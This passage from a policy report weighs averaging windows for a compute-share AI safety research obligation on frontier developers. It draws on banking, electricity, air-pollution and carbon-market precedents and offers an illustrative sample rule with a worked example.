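Frontier developers have published very little about choosing a window length. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute allocation to see where developers focus their efforts and how this changes over time. But the July snapshot covers only one week, so it can't show any change.

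More detailed records come from smaller operations. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines two clusters, Seren and Kalos. Pretraining made up 0.9 percent of jobs but 69.5 percent of chip time on Seren, and 3.2 percent of jobs but 94 percent of chip time on Kalos. Model tests were the most common jobs on both clusters but used only 0.8 percent of the chip time on Kalos.

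If each cluster had been subject to a 25 percent safety minimum, Seren's operators could have met it without cutting pretraining, since they had 30.5 percent of the chip time left for everything else. Kalos's operators had only 6 percent left. A longer window would not have helped them, because the average share left over the whole period was too low.

The mix of work can also change between phases of a project. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-chip cluster in Japan dedicated to one language model project. A few large jobs took most of the chip time, but use shifted towards medium-sized jobs as the project moved from initial training to refinement. The cluster's designers sized it to finish one substantial training job within four months. A company with only one such cluster could reasonably ask for a window longer than a quarter.

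### Large training runs

The largest developers have less need for one. Suppose a training run takes a fraction *u* of the counted chips for *T* days, and the developer puts all its other chips into safety work until it catches up. If the run takes no more than 1 − *r* of the chips, or 75 percent when the required share is 25 percent, the developer can meet even a continuous floor. If the run takes more, the developer needs a longer window:

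shortest workable window = *uT*/(1 − *r*)

A run that takes 90 percent of the chips for 60 days needs a window of at least 72 days.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how long such a run might last. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, each with a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The estimate here assumes that OpenAI uses half of the chips for research and that they reach 20 percent of peak speed in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53, would then take a little over three days if it used every research chip. A run ten times as large would take about 34 days and need a 45-day window.

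Few developers would stop every other experiment for a month. If OpenAI gave the larger run half its research chips instead, the run would take 67 days, but a continuous floor of 25 percent would still be feasible. These figures are rough, and a developer can't always move jobs freely between data centers. Even so, training runs alone seem unlikely to justify an annual window for a developer of this size.

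### Testing, outages and new chips

Safety testing bunches up before a release, when a developer has a finished model to examine and a date to meet. On Kalos, testing used so little compute that even a large increase would hardly have changed the safety share. Those were mostly routine model tests, and safety tests may need more compute. However, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Bunching is probably a bigger problem for an obligation that counts researchers' time, because a company can move chips between projects in a day but may need months to hire or retrain people.

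The effect of an outage is easier to quantify. Suppose all of a developer's safety research runs in one data center, which shuts down for two days while the rest of the company keeps working. To average 25 percent over a week, the developer must reach 35 percent on the other five days. The required share falls to 26.8 percent in a 30-day window, 25.6 percent in a 90-day window, and 25.1 percent in a year, so most of the benefit comes from moving from a weekly window to a monthly one. Under a continuous floor, the developer fails on the first day of the outage no matter how much safety work it did before.

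New hardware can lower the safety share just as suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If a developer with 600,000 H100s and a safety share of 25 percent added that much capacity in one day and used it all for other work, the share would fall to 14 percent.

A regulator can solve most of this problem without a longer window by defining the total to exclude idle chips. Dean and Larsen put spare chips, downtime and racks that have not started work in a separate idle category. Under this definition, new chips don't count until the developer switches them on, and by then it can have safety jobs ready for a quarter of them.

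### Work done only to meet the number

A short window could also lead developers to run low-value jobs. A 25 percent minimum would require Anthropic to roughly quadruple safety's share of its research compute, which was 6 percent in its July snapshot. Under a daily floor, it would have to use that much compute on safety every day, even when its researchers had no worthwhile experiment ready, and the easiest way might be to rerun old tests.

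An annual window lets researchers wait for a better experiment, but it can create the same problem on a larger scale. A developer that leaves its safety work until October must suddenly find useful safety experiments for every research chip it has. Researchers can plan better when they know how much compute they will have each month. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* describes clusters without that assurance, where testing jobs waited longest in the queue, although they were short and needed the fewest chips, because the operators had reserved most of the chips for pretraining.

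Auditors can look for filler directly. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, which auditors would draw at random in proportion to each project's compute. If filler used a fifth of the compute outside capability research, the chance that the sample included none of it would be about 1 in 800. Someone would still have to recognize it as filler, which is difficult because even good safety experiments often find nothing.

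### What a shorter window prevents

A shorter window reduces both the longest burst and the time before a regulator can act.

A shorter window also gives a developer less time to accumulate better algorithms for its next model. Lifland warns that accumulating them could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumes. With an annual window, a developer could spend nine months on algorithms and three on safety, then train a much stronger model in January without breaking the rule.

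### Banks at the end of the quarter

Developers might also comply only on the days auditors check. Banks have done this with their leverage ratio, which is their capital divided by their total exposures. The Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018) explains that banks must keep this ratio at 3 percent or higher at all times, but need to calculate it for public disclosure only at the end of each quarter. Some countries require more frequent calculations.

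Banks can raise their leverage ratio for a few days by cutting back on repos, which are short-term secured loans. American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* describes a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) comparison of countries with different rules. The United States and Britain require banks to report daily averages, while France, Germany and Switzerland use period-end figures. Banks' dollar borrowing from US money market funds, which lend to them through repos, rose and fell in pronounced cycles, especially for banks from countries that used quarter-end figures. The BIS analysts warned that the leverage ratio "may end up being met only four times a year."

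Banks in these countries differ in other ways, but they were borrowing dollars in the same market, so a general seasonal lull can't easily explain why one group had larger swings. According to the ECB, repo volumes at 23 large banks in the European banking union fell at the end of each year from 2014 to 2023, sometimes by more than 20 percent of the third-quarter amount.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics* finds that repos fell at quarter-end and year-end because banks wanted fewer of them, not because lenders offered less money. Banks with leverage ratios below the median cut their repos more than other banks. Researchers at the Basel Committee found a similar pattern in confidential data on 70 large banks, according to Euromoney's *Basel to banks*. Year-end figures for repo lending and some derivatives were lower than the quarterly figures, and the difference was larger at banks with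 more to gain.

The Committee responded in *Revisions to leverage ratio disclosure requirements* (2019) by telling banks to publish figures based on both quarter-end and daily-average values for repos and similar transactions, so that the gap would be visible. It later proposed that banks report annual averages instead of year-end values for the scores that identify the world's most systemically important banks, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

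For AI developers, this evidence supports averages over snapshots more strongly than it supports short windows over long ones. The banks were already under a continuous rule, but they could get around its purpose because the public saw their figures for only four days a year. The Committee's later remedy was an average over a full year. Suppose a developer normally spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and a regulator measures only one week in each quarter. The developer can show 25 percent by doing extra safety work in that week alone. If the regulator averages all 13 weeks, showing 25 percent takes 13 times as much extra work.

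The comparison with banks is weaker for real safety research, because a developer that does it for a week keeps what it learned, while a bank that rebuilds its repos in January is as exposed as it was in November. Relabeling jobs is closer to what the banks did, because a developer could call a capability project safety work for a few days and then change the label back. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that still slows AI progress when companies reframe their activities to avoid it.

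### Matching electricity by the year or by the hour

Companies that promise to use only clean electricity face a choice much like the one between annual and continuous windows. Under annual matching, a company buys as much clean electricity over the year as it uses. Under hourly matching, it must match its use in every hour, so extra solar power at noon doesn't make up for coal power at night.

EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, which models the US energy system, found that annual matching achieved only 13 to 38 percent of the carbon reductions that hourly matching did. For hydrogen made with electricity, Princeton ZERO Lab found annual matching almost entirely ineffective at reducing emissions. This is partly because the grid is dirtier in some hours than in others, so excess clean power in one hour may not cancel the emissions from a shortfall in another.

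These results come from models and vary with the setting. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) finds that hourly matching still reduces emissions significantly as grids become cleaner. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* also finds that hourly matching can reduce emissions, but that the effect depends on policy, region and available technology.

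Cost is the main objection to hourly matching. The premium is high for companies aiming for 100 percent, particularly above about 90 percent, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Hourly matching of Scope 2 emissions can further incentivise decarbonisation*. Weather adds to the expense. Giovanniello and Mallapragada (2026) note that studies of hourly and annual matching typically use a single year's weather, and NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* discusses how much solar and wind output can vary. A regulator who estimated the cost of a short window from one smooth year of AI development could similarly underestimate it, because another year might have more outages or delayed training runs.

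WattTime says higher costs might lead fewer companies to take part, which could matter a great deal for a voluntary AI pledge. But if emission reductions are proportional to participation, EPRI's range implies that hourly matching would have to drive away 62 to 87 percent of participants before annual matching cut emissions as much. A legal duty avoids this problem because developers can't opt out, although it might encourage some to move work abroad.

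Partial matching may be a cheaper compromise. Zero Carbon Analytics cites a study in which matching 80 to 90 percent of hourly use lowered the cost and kept the emission benefits. A safety rule could similarly require a developer to meet a daily floor on 90 percent of the days in a quarter. This would allow for nine days of outages, but a developer could also use those days for a deliberate burst, which could last 18 days if it spanned two quarters.

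The electricity results apply to AI because an annual average treats unequal periods as equal. Extra safety work in a quiet month may not make up for a shortfall while a developer is training a much stronger model. But safety research done in March can still protect people in September, whereas a company needs storage to use noon's solar power at midnight. The electricity evidence is therefore a better argument against catching up on safety work late than against doing it early.

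The choice of window may not by itself make a developer do more safety work. WattTime's *Hourly matching without additionality has little to no impact on emissions reductions* argues that hourly matching does little if companies buy power from plants that would have run anyway. A developer could likewise meet a strict monthly test by counting existing work that it had not previously labeled as safety work. The auditor would see a higher safety share even though the developer was doing no more to make its models safe.

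### Raising the share when the window lengthens

Air pollution regulators have dealt with the same trade-off by allowing longer averages only with tighter limits. The US standard for sulfur dioxide, a lung irritant that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, applies to hourly concentrations in the air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to recommend that limits on a plant's emissions be averaged over a period no longer than the standard's. Industry objected that emissions vary with the sulfur in the fuel and the load on the plant. Environmental groups replied that longer averages would let plants exceed safe levels for short periods.

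In EPA's *Guidance for 1-Hour SO2 Nonattainment Area SIP Submissions* (2014), the agency allowed averages of up to 30 days, but it expects states to lower the limit enough to make it about as strict as an hourly one. The recommended method has six steps:

1. Use a weather and pollution model to find the highest hourly emission rate that still meets the air standard. In EPA's example, this is 1,831 pounds an hour.
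2. Collect hourly emissions data from a plant with the same kind of pollution controls.
3. Calculate 30-day averages from those data.
4. Find the 99th percentile of the hourly figures and of the 30-day averages. In the example, these are 493 and 338 pounds an hour.
5. Divide the second by the first, which gives 0.685.
6. Multiply the hourly limit by this ratio. The 30-day limit is 1,254 pounds an hour, about 31 percent lower.

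The right reduction depends on how much emissions vary. EPA applied the method to 615 coal-burning sources and found an average 30-day ratio of 0.79 for those without advanced sulfur controls, 0.71 for those with wet scrubbers, and 0.63 for those with dry scrubbers. For 24-hour averages, the ratios were 0.93, 0.89 and 0.81, so the shorter window needed a smaller reduction.

A regulator can adapt this method to a safety effort obligation by treating compute used for anything except safety work as the emissions. Suppose the regulator would ideally limit other work to 75 percent of compute every day. In the developer's past records, the 99th percentile of that share is 90 percent for single days and 81 percent for 30-day averages. Dividing 81 by 90 gives a ratio of 0.9, so the 30-day limit on other work would be 67.5 percent, and the required safety share would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent.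 If the 99th percentile for 90-day averages were 78 percent, a quarterly window would require a safety share of 35 percent.

These inputs are invented, because no developer has published daily records. Reliable inputs would be hard to get even with full access. EPA wants at least three to five years of hourly data from stable operation, but a frontier developer's compute may quadruple in one year. A developer that expected the calculation could also make its past use look steadier than usual to get a smaller adjustment.

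A more serious difference is that power plant operators don't usually choose when their emissions peak. EPA accepts longer averages because occasional spikes are unlikely to keep coinciding with the weather that traps pollution near the ground. It tested this by simulating one scenario 100 times with the plant's emissions randomly reassigned, and pollution stayed well below the standard every time. An AI developer's low-safety periods would not be random, because it would be most tempted to cut safety work while racing to train a stronger model, which is also when the danger may rise fastest.

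A regulator can't reasonably offset this kind of deliberate burst by raising the share. With a 25 percent share, a rolling 30-day window limits a developer that can switch all its chips to a burst of 22.5 days. To keep that limit, the regulator would have to raise the share to 75 percent in a 90-day window and to 94 percent in an annual one. EPA's adjustment is therefore useful for accidental variation, but a rule with a long window needs a separate limit on bursts. EPA says that extra limits on spikes are especially important for plants whose emissions are often high.

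EPA reserves longer averages for sources that would find an hourly limit extremely difficult to meet because their emissions normally vary so much. AI regulators could similarly start with a short window and allow a longer one, with a higher required share, only for developers whose logs show they need it.

### Comparing the four lengths

A rolling 30-day window looks like the best starting point for compute at a large developer. It is long enough to absorb short outages, and it lets a developer train a model with up to three quarters of its counted chips without failing the test. It is also somewhat stricter than a 47-day window, which would match an old quarterly window at METR's main estimate of the current pace. A quarterly window is easier to justify for a smaller developer whose only cluster is used for little else during a training run.

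The table assumes a required share of 25 percent, rolling windows for all but the continuous floor, and a developer that can switch all its counted chips to safety work.

| Window | What it tolerates | What it prevents | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, checked daily | Training runs that use up to 75% of the chips, but no outage that stops safety work for a day | Any day below the required share | Accidental breaches, constant scheduling and a strong temptation to run filler jobs | As a low minimum alongside a longer average, or when AI is advancing so fast that a month is too long |
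| Monthly | Two-day outages, if the developer aims for about 27%; training runs that use up to 75% of the chips | Bursts longer than 22.5 days | Developers must slow or split training runs that would take nearly every chip for weeks | Large developers with many chips and reliable daily logs |
| Quarterly | A training run that uses every chip for up to about 67 days | Bursts longer than 2.25 months | A developer can train a strong model first and do the safety work afterwards | Smaller developers with one main cluster, preferably with a higher required share |
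| Annual | Almost any training schedule, and slow changes in staff or budgets | Bursts longer than 9 months | Regulators may find a breach only after several new models | Spending and hiring targets while AI is advancing slowly; a poor choice for frontier compute |

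## Combining limits and handling shortfalls and surpluses

A rolling monthly window lets a developer stop safety work for three weeks, while a continuous floor puts the developer in breach during any outage. A drafter can reduce both problems by combining a long average with a short-term minimum and banning steps that later safety work can't undo. Workplace safety law has combined limits this way for decades.

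### Three limits on one solvent

Toluene is a solvent used in paints and glues, and breathing too much of it can have a narcotic effect. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Airborne Contaminants* sets three limits on workers' exposure. The average over an eight-hour day may not exceed 10 parts per million (ppm), the average over any 15 minutes may not exceed 150 ppm, and the concentration may never exceed 500 ppm.

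A daily average limit of 10 ppm over eight hours allows 80 ppm-hours of exposure. If that were the only limit, a worker could take in all of it in one minute at 4,800 ppm. The 15-minute limit allows at most 37.5 ppm-hours in any 15 minutes, less than half the day's total. One minute at 2,250 ppm would still meet both averaged limits, and only the ceiling prevents it.

The federal limits are looser. OSHA's *TABLE Z-2* allows an average of 200 ppm and a ceiling of 300 ppm, with a peak of up to 500 ppm for at most 10 minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Air contaminants* requires employers to make up for any such peak with lower exposure in the same shift, not a later one.

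In a safety effort obligation, the long average would ensure that the total amount of work gets done, and the short-term minimum would limit how far safety work could fall behind in the meantime. The equivalent of the ceiling would be a ban on certain steps, such as starting a larger training run, while safety work is behind.

Each limit has to rule out something the others allow. A weekly minimum of 25 percent would make a 90-day average of 25 percent redundant, and a weekly minimum of 2 percent would hardly matter. Indian banks face a fairly tight combination of limits. According to Probe42's *RBI*, they must hold a required average balance at the central bank over each fortnight and at least 90 percent of that requirement every day. For a required average safety share of 25 percent, the equivalent daily minimum would be 22.5 percent.

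That would leave a developer little room to schedule training runs. A weekly minimum of 15 percent leaves more room and still cuts the largest deficit a developer could build up within a 90-day window by about half, from 16.9 days of full compute to 7.9.

### How long a surplus should last

Companies in California's emissions trading system must hand in one permit, usually an allowance issued by the state, for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. The California Air Resources Board accepts allowances issued for that year or any earlier year, so a surplus doesn't expire. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide, because a ton kept out of the air does similar good in either year. But safety research on weak models may not apply to much stronger ones, and unlimited carry-over would let a developer do a few months of safety work and then none for the rest of the year.

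The US Federal Reserve instead limited the amount banks could carry over. It proposed doubling this allowance for reserve balances to $50,000 or 4 percent of the required balances, whichever was larger (Federal Reserve, 1992). A developer that uses 1 million chip-hours a day and must devote 25 percent to safety work owes 22.5 million chip-hours over 90 days. A 4 percent allowance would let it carry over 900,000 chip-hours, slightly less than one day of its full compute.

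The Federal Reserve's *Reserve Requirements of Depository Institutions* (2012) replaced carry-over with a penalty-free band around the requirement. The band is no longer in use, because US reserve ratios have been zero since March 2020 (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *Reserves Administration Frequently Asked Questions*). A band is a sensible way to forgive small measurement errors, but a developer that wants to do as little as possible will aim for the bottom of it. If the band extends one percentage point below the requirement, a regulator that wants 25 percent has to require 26.

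A rolling window needs no separate carry-over rule, because extra safety work already raises the average until it leaves the window. For example, a 90-day window counts it for 90 days. If a drafter also lets developers save the surplus in a separate account, they can count the same work twice.

This expiry can surprise a developer. Suppose it does extra safety work in January and uses the surplus to do less in February. In April, January's extra work drops out of the window while February's low weeks remain. The developer then has to do extra work again, even if it has kept to exactly 25 percent since March.

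Under the 2022 version of China's rules on work-safety funds, companies in many hazardous industries set money aside every month, often based on the previous year's revenue, and can carry unspent money into the next year. A company can therefore save the required amount in a month without making anything safer. A compute rule has the same weakness if it counts chips that a developer has reserved for safety research, so it should count only the chip-hours that safety jobs have used.

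### How late a developer may pay

California mostly forbids companies to borrow allowances from later years, but it lets them delay handing in much of what they owe. The California Code of Regulations' *Annual Compliance Obligation* requires them to cover only 30 percent of the previous year's emissions each year, and the rest falls due after a compliance period of two or three years. In the current period, which runs from 2024 through 2026, a factory that emits 100,000 tons a year would hand in 30,000 allowances by November 2025, another 30,000 by November 2026, and the remaining 240,000 by November 2027.

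Four fifths of the total is therefore due ten months after the period ends. If AI regulators copied this schedule, Gan's 18-month takeoff period could begin and end before a developer had to do most of its safety work.

California has also let independent merchant refineries postpone the large November 2027 payment until November 2029, though they must still make a 30 percent payment in 2027. The amendments allowing this, described in the California Air Resources Board's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation*, took effect on September 1, 2026. An AI developer that expected a similar concession would have less reason to catch up on time.

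Under the California Code of Regulations' *Untimely Surrender of Compliance Instruments by a Covered Entity*, a company that is 1,000 allowances short at the deadline must hand in 4,000, generally within days of the state's next auction or reserve sale. If it doesn't, the Code's *Violations* adds a separate violation every 45 days for each missing allowance.

Euro-area banks have much less time. Their end-of-day reserves must meet the requirement on average over each maintenance period (European Central Bank, 2021), which lasts five to eight weeks according to *Reserve maintenance*, a page from Austria's central bank (OeNB). Unlike India's rule, this one sets no daily minimum.

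Under European Central Bank rules, a bank that falls short of its reserve requirement pays 2.5 percentage points more than the central bank's overnight lending rate on its average daily shortfall. If the lending rate were 2.5 percent, an average shortfall of €100 million over six weeks would cost about €580,000. Borrowing the money would cost half as much, so a bank has no reason to choose the penalty. Repeated failures can raise the extra charge to as much as 5 points, or the whole penalty rate to as much as twice the lending rate, according to OeNB's *Noncompliance with minimum reserve requirements*.

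These penalties work well partly because companies can buy allowances and banks can borrow reserves. A developer can't buy safety research that it should have done three months ago. Making it do four times the missing work could also encourage filler, because its researchers may not have that many useful experiments ready.

Euro-area banks also know their reserve requirement before each period starts, because the central bank calculates it from balance-sheet figures about two months old. A similar rule would help developers plan, but it would set the requirement too low when compute grows quickly. If compute doubles every six months, 25 percent of the compute a developer had two months ago is only about 20 percent of what it has now.

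A shortfall can also lower the next target if that target is based on past spending. American education law addresses this problem. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school district that receives federal money for special education generally can't spend less of its own money on it than it did the year before. If it does, the next year's target is based on what it should have spent. Regulators should treat AI safety work the same way, so that a bad quarter doesn't lower the next requirement.

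However, this "maintenance of effort" rule protects an amount of spending. For compute, regulators should instead protect a share of the total, because a fixed amount, like the one in OpenAI's pledge, becomes a smaller share as the total grows.

The time a developer needs to clear a deficit depends on how far it can raise its safety share. If the required share is 25 percent, a developer that owes 1.4 days of full compute needs a little over 9 days at a 40 percent safety share, but 28 days at 30 percent. The regulator should set a deadline that a developer making a serious effort can meet. It should also require the developer to do the work it owes, because the low days eventually drop out of a rolling window and the average can recover without the shortfall being made up.

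### Exemptions for outages

A weekly minimum of 15 percent leaves room for most outages. Suppose a developer normally gives 25 percent of its compute to safety, and all its safety work stops for two days while the rest of the company carries on. Its share for the week is still 17.9 percent. After a three-day outage it needs slightly more than 26 percent on the other four days to meet the minimum, and after a four-day outage it needs 35 percent on the other three.

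Exemptions are therefore necessary only for failures that last most of a week. India provides a useful model. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Reserve Bank of India (2020) gave banks more day-to-day freedom for a stated period, March 28 to June 26, by lowering the daily minimum from 90 to 80 percent of the requirement.

With a broad exemption for outages, a developer might put its safety jobs in its least reliable data center, since an outage there would excuse it from the rule. Broad exemptions also give officials discretion. According to the AI Futures Project, one advantage of compute rules is that they apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government can't use them to punish a company it dislikes. Letting an official waive the rule for one company and refuse another would weaken that advantage. Drafters can limit both problems by defining an outage precisely, relaxing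 only the weekly minimum, and allowing only one exemption per quarter.

### Why a developer might not catch up

A developer may intend to catch up when it starts a burst and have good reasons not to by the end.

The burst itself can change its incentives. Let *v* be the value to the developer of a chip-hour of capability research, *p* the penalty for each chip-hour of safety work it fails to make up, and *q* the chance that someone will still be enforcing the rule when the work is due. If only money matters, it pays to catch up when:

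*v* < *q* × *p*

Suppose *v* is $4, *p* is $10 and *q* is 90 percent. The expected penalty is $9, which is more than *v*, so the developer should catch up. But if the burst produces a model that triples the value of its research compute, *v* rises to $12 and the developer does better by paying the penalty. The developer may also be so far ahead by then that it no longer needs its rivals to keep to the agreement, or can persuade the government that enforcing the rule would waste a national lead.

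The rule may also end before a shortfall or surplus is settled. Ontario joined California's carbon market in January 2018 and abruptly scrapped its own system in the middle of that year, according to IETA's *Business brief California ETS* (2025).

AI agreements could be even shorter-lived. The AI Futures Project thinks a US slowdown without a similar one in China could gain at most about a year, and suggests that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. If the obligation were an annual average, the safety work might come due just as the government dropped the rule. If the rule has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, the chance that it ends within nine months is 37 percent, compared with only about 3 percent within three weeks.

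When an agreement ends, developers can also move chips from safety work to capability research. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could make the takeoff very fast if an international agreement dissolved.

Rivals may also misread a burst. If developers publish their safety shares every two weeks, competitors will soon notice a burst, but they can't tell whether the developer plans to catch up or has abandoned the agreement. A cautious rival might start its own burst in case the developer has defected. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about voluntary limits on risk. It thinks trusted assessments could let companies reduce risk step by step, but that one company's defection could send everyone back to racing. A long averaging window makes this worse because a permitted burst can look like a defection for months.

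### Penalties, deposits and a bar on training

Penalties can make a shortfall less attractive to developers if they rise with the value of compute. A fine set in dollars at the start of the year may be too small by the end. The European Central Bank's penalty rises automatically with its lending rate, and a regulator could similarly tie the fine to the market price of chip time. But that price may be well below what a leading developer expects to gain from its own research, and a fine has no effect if a catastrophe leaves nobody to collect it.

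With a deposit, the developer pays in advance and gets the money back only if it complies. This avoids a long fight over collection, but the deposit has to be worth more than the lead the developer could gain by not complying. A deposit also fails if the developer gets it back when the agreement collapses, so the contract could instead send the money to outside safety researchers if the developer is in deficit when the agreement ends. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet its safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Such donations could also help a developer catch up when its own researchers have too few experiments ready.

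A ban on borrowing removes much of the need for such a deposit. If a developer must build up a surplus before it can do less safety work, it has already done the work by the time its incentives change.

If a developer still falls into deficit, barring it from larger training runs is a stronger deterrent than a fixed fine. The developer loses a week of progress for each week of delay, so the penalty grows as progress speeds up. The bar also addresses the danger directly, because the developer can't take the next capability step until it has caught up.

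The delay does less harm to a developer whose compute is growing, though. In Gan's model, a developer that starts a year late can follow the same research path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. After a two-week delay, the share it needs is about 5 percent smaller, but it still reaches each milestone two weeks late.

A developer can get around a bar on new runs by starting a large run while in compliance and then cutting its safety work. The rule therefore also needs to stop the developer from using a new, stronger model internally while in deficit. The AI Futures Project's proposal to let only models at least nine months old do AI research is a permanent version of this restriction. To enforce either restriction, auditors have to know which model is doing the research, as Gan points out. Both restrictions should still allow the developer to test the new model's safety.

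Even both restrictions together can fail. A developer could use the burst to develop better algorithms and train with them later, or its existing models might already be strong enough to speed up research dangerously. It could also hide a training run or split it into smaller ones. If its government decides that winning a race matters more than the rule, it may lift the ban.

### A sample rule

The following text is an illustration of how these choices fit together, and its numbers would need testing before anyone adopted them.

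1. In every period of 90 days, the developer must use at least 25 percent of its counted compute for safety work. An auditor checks this at the end of each day.
2. In every week from Monday to Sunday, the developer must use at least 15 percent for safety work.
3. Safety work counts towards the average for 90 days. There is no other carry-over.
4. The developer may not borrow. If its 90-day average falls below 25 percent, it is in breach and in deficit, whatever it plans to do later.
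5. The deficit lasts until the average is back to 25 percent and the developer has made up the largest shortfall with safety work beyond the usual 25 percent. It has 30 days from the first day of the deficit to do this.
6. If the developer misses the weekly minimum, it is also in deficit until it has made up the missing work in the same way.
7. While in deficit, the developer may not start a training run larger than any it has done before. It also may not use a stronger model internally, except to test the model's safety.
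8. If an outage beyond the developer's control stops its safety work for at least four days, the auditor may waive the weekly minimum for that week, at most once a quarter. The 90-day average and the restrictions in clause 7 still apply.

The rule would also need to define "larger run" and "stronger model". A run's size should include reinforcement learning and other later training, and an independent tester should judge a model's strength.

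### Twenty-six weeks under the sample rule

Suppose a developer uses 1 million chip-hours a day and has kept its safety share at 25 percent for the past 90 days. The share is constant within each week. The figures in the table are invented, and both averages are for the end of the stated weeks.

| Weeks | Main activity | Safety share | 90-day average | Average since week 1 | Result under the sample rule |
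|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Extra safety tests | 30% | 26.6% | 30.0% | Passes |
| 5–8 | A large training run | 20% | 25.0% | 25.0% | Passes |
| 9–10 | The run takes longer than planned | 15% | 23.4% | 23.0% | In breach from Monday of week 9 |
| 11–12 | Catch-up | 40% | 25.8% | 25.8% | Clears the deficit on Wednesday of week 12 |
| 13–14 | A larger training run begins | 25% | 25.3% | 25.7% | Passes |
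| 15–16 | More safety work as the early surplus expires | 30% | 25.3% | 26.3% | Passes |
| 17–26 | Normal work | 25% | 25.8% | 25.8% | Passes |

The developer starts its first training run legally. By the end of week 4, it has a surplus of 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for four weeks at a 20 percent safety share. Then the run takes longer than planned, and the developer moves more chips from safety work to finish it. Its safety share never goes below the weekly minimum, but it has no surplus left, so its 90-day average falls below 25 percent on the first day of week 9.

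By the end of week 10, the deficit is 1.4 million chip-hours. Without the weekly minimum, the developer could have stopped safety work entirely in those two weeks and built up a deficit of 3.5 million.

The developer now has a stronger model that it wants to use for research, and it had planned to start an even larger run in week 11. Clause 7 prevents both. The developer raises its safety share to 40 percent and clears the deficit after ten days. This is 23 days after the breach began, within the 30-day deadline. The developer can then use the new model internally, and it starts the larger run in week 13, two weeks late. If it had raised its share only to 30 percent, it would have missed the deadline.

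The extra work in weeks 15 and 16 replaces the surplus from the first month as it leaves the window. If the developer had stayed at 25 percent, it would have fallen into deficit again on the last day of week 15, even though its average since week 1 was still above 25 percent. A drawback of the rule is that a developer has to forecast its average several weeks ahead, and some of the deficits it must avoid come from old work leaving the window rather than from a new cut in safety work.

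The example also shows a gap in clause 7, which applies only to new runs: the first training run continued for two weeks while the developer was in deficit. A stricter rule could require a developer in deficit to pause its current run immediately, or require it to have enough surplus to cover delays before starting a run.

With the same record, the developer could still pass an annual rule. Its average halfway through the year is 25.8 percent, and if the developer stays at 25 percent for the remaining 26 weeks, it finishes the year at 25.4 percent with no breach.

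It also wouldn't have needed to catch up in week 11. It could have started using its new model and begun the larger run immediately, kept its safety share at 25 percent until mid-December, and raised it to 35 percent for the last two weeks of the year. The annual average would have been exactly 25 percent, but the developer would have made up the missing safety work about 40 weeks later, after training the larger model.

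## Checking compliance before it is too late

In the 26-week example, the sample rule kept the developer from starting a larger training run while it was in deficit. That works only if an auditor learns about the deficit within days. If the auditor finds out a year later, the developer has already trained the larger model.

### Adding up the delay

Between the start of a burst and a sanction, the averaging window has to end, the developer has to report its safety share, and an auditor has to check the report. The developer may then dispute the finding. The table adds up illustrative durations for these steps under an annual rule and a fortnightly one.

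| Step | Annual rule | Fortnightly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging window | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Report | 3 months | 1 week |
| Audit | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Dispute | 3 months | 4 weeks |
| Total | 21 months | 9 weeks |

If a burst begins on the first day of Gan's 18-month takeoff period, the sanction comes three months after the period has ended under the annual rule, but when AI has made about 3 percent of the capability gain under the fortnightly rule. Gan also cites forecasts that put the median takeoff period between 9 and 18 months. A 9-month takeoff would end before the first annual window closed.

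Even nine weeks can be too long. At full speed in Gan's scenario, AI makes less than 10 percent of the capability gain in the nine weeks after a burst begins, if it begins before about month 11. But if the burst begins nine weeks before the end, AI makes the last 41 percent of the gain before any sanction arrives.

With fixed windows, the delay can exceed 21 months. A developer could do only safety work from January through March 2027 and none from April 2027 through December 2028. It would pass the test for 2027 and fail the one for 2028, so the sanction would come in September 2029, 30 months after safety work stopped. The rule could shorten this delay by three months by declaring a breach as soon as catching up becomes impossible, around October 1, 2028.

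Most developers would be in breach sooner under a rolling window. A developer that has kept its safety share at exactly 25 percent is in breach on the first day of a burst, however long the window is. One that has just done a lot of safety work can stop for up to 22.5 days before it is in breach of a rolling 30-day window. If it reports every two weeks and the other steps take as long as in the fortnightly rule, the sanction comes after about 12 weeks at most.

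The audit is probably the hardest step to keep short. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and if every audit took that long, the fortnightly rule would need 18 weeks instead of nine. A routine check of a ledger should be quicker than a first study of how fast a company's research is advancing. But it will be quick only if the auditor already has access to the records and knows how the company labels its jobs.

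### Acting before the dispute ends

The audit and the dispute take up six of the nine weeks. A regulator doesn't have to wait for them if the ban on larger training runs takes effect as soon as a developer reports a failing share. The delay is then three weeks under the fortnightly rule, but still 15 months under the annual one.

A developer that reports a failing share by mistake may lose six weeks of training even if it later wins its dispute, and that is a long delay when it is racing competitors. A quick recount of the disputed jobs would limit the loss, and a developer could avoid most mistakes by checking its numbers before it publishes them.

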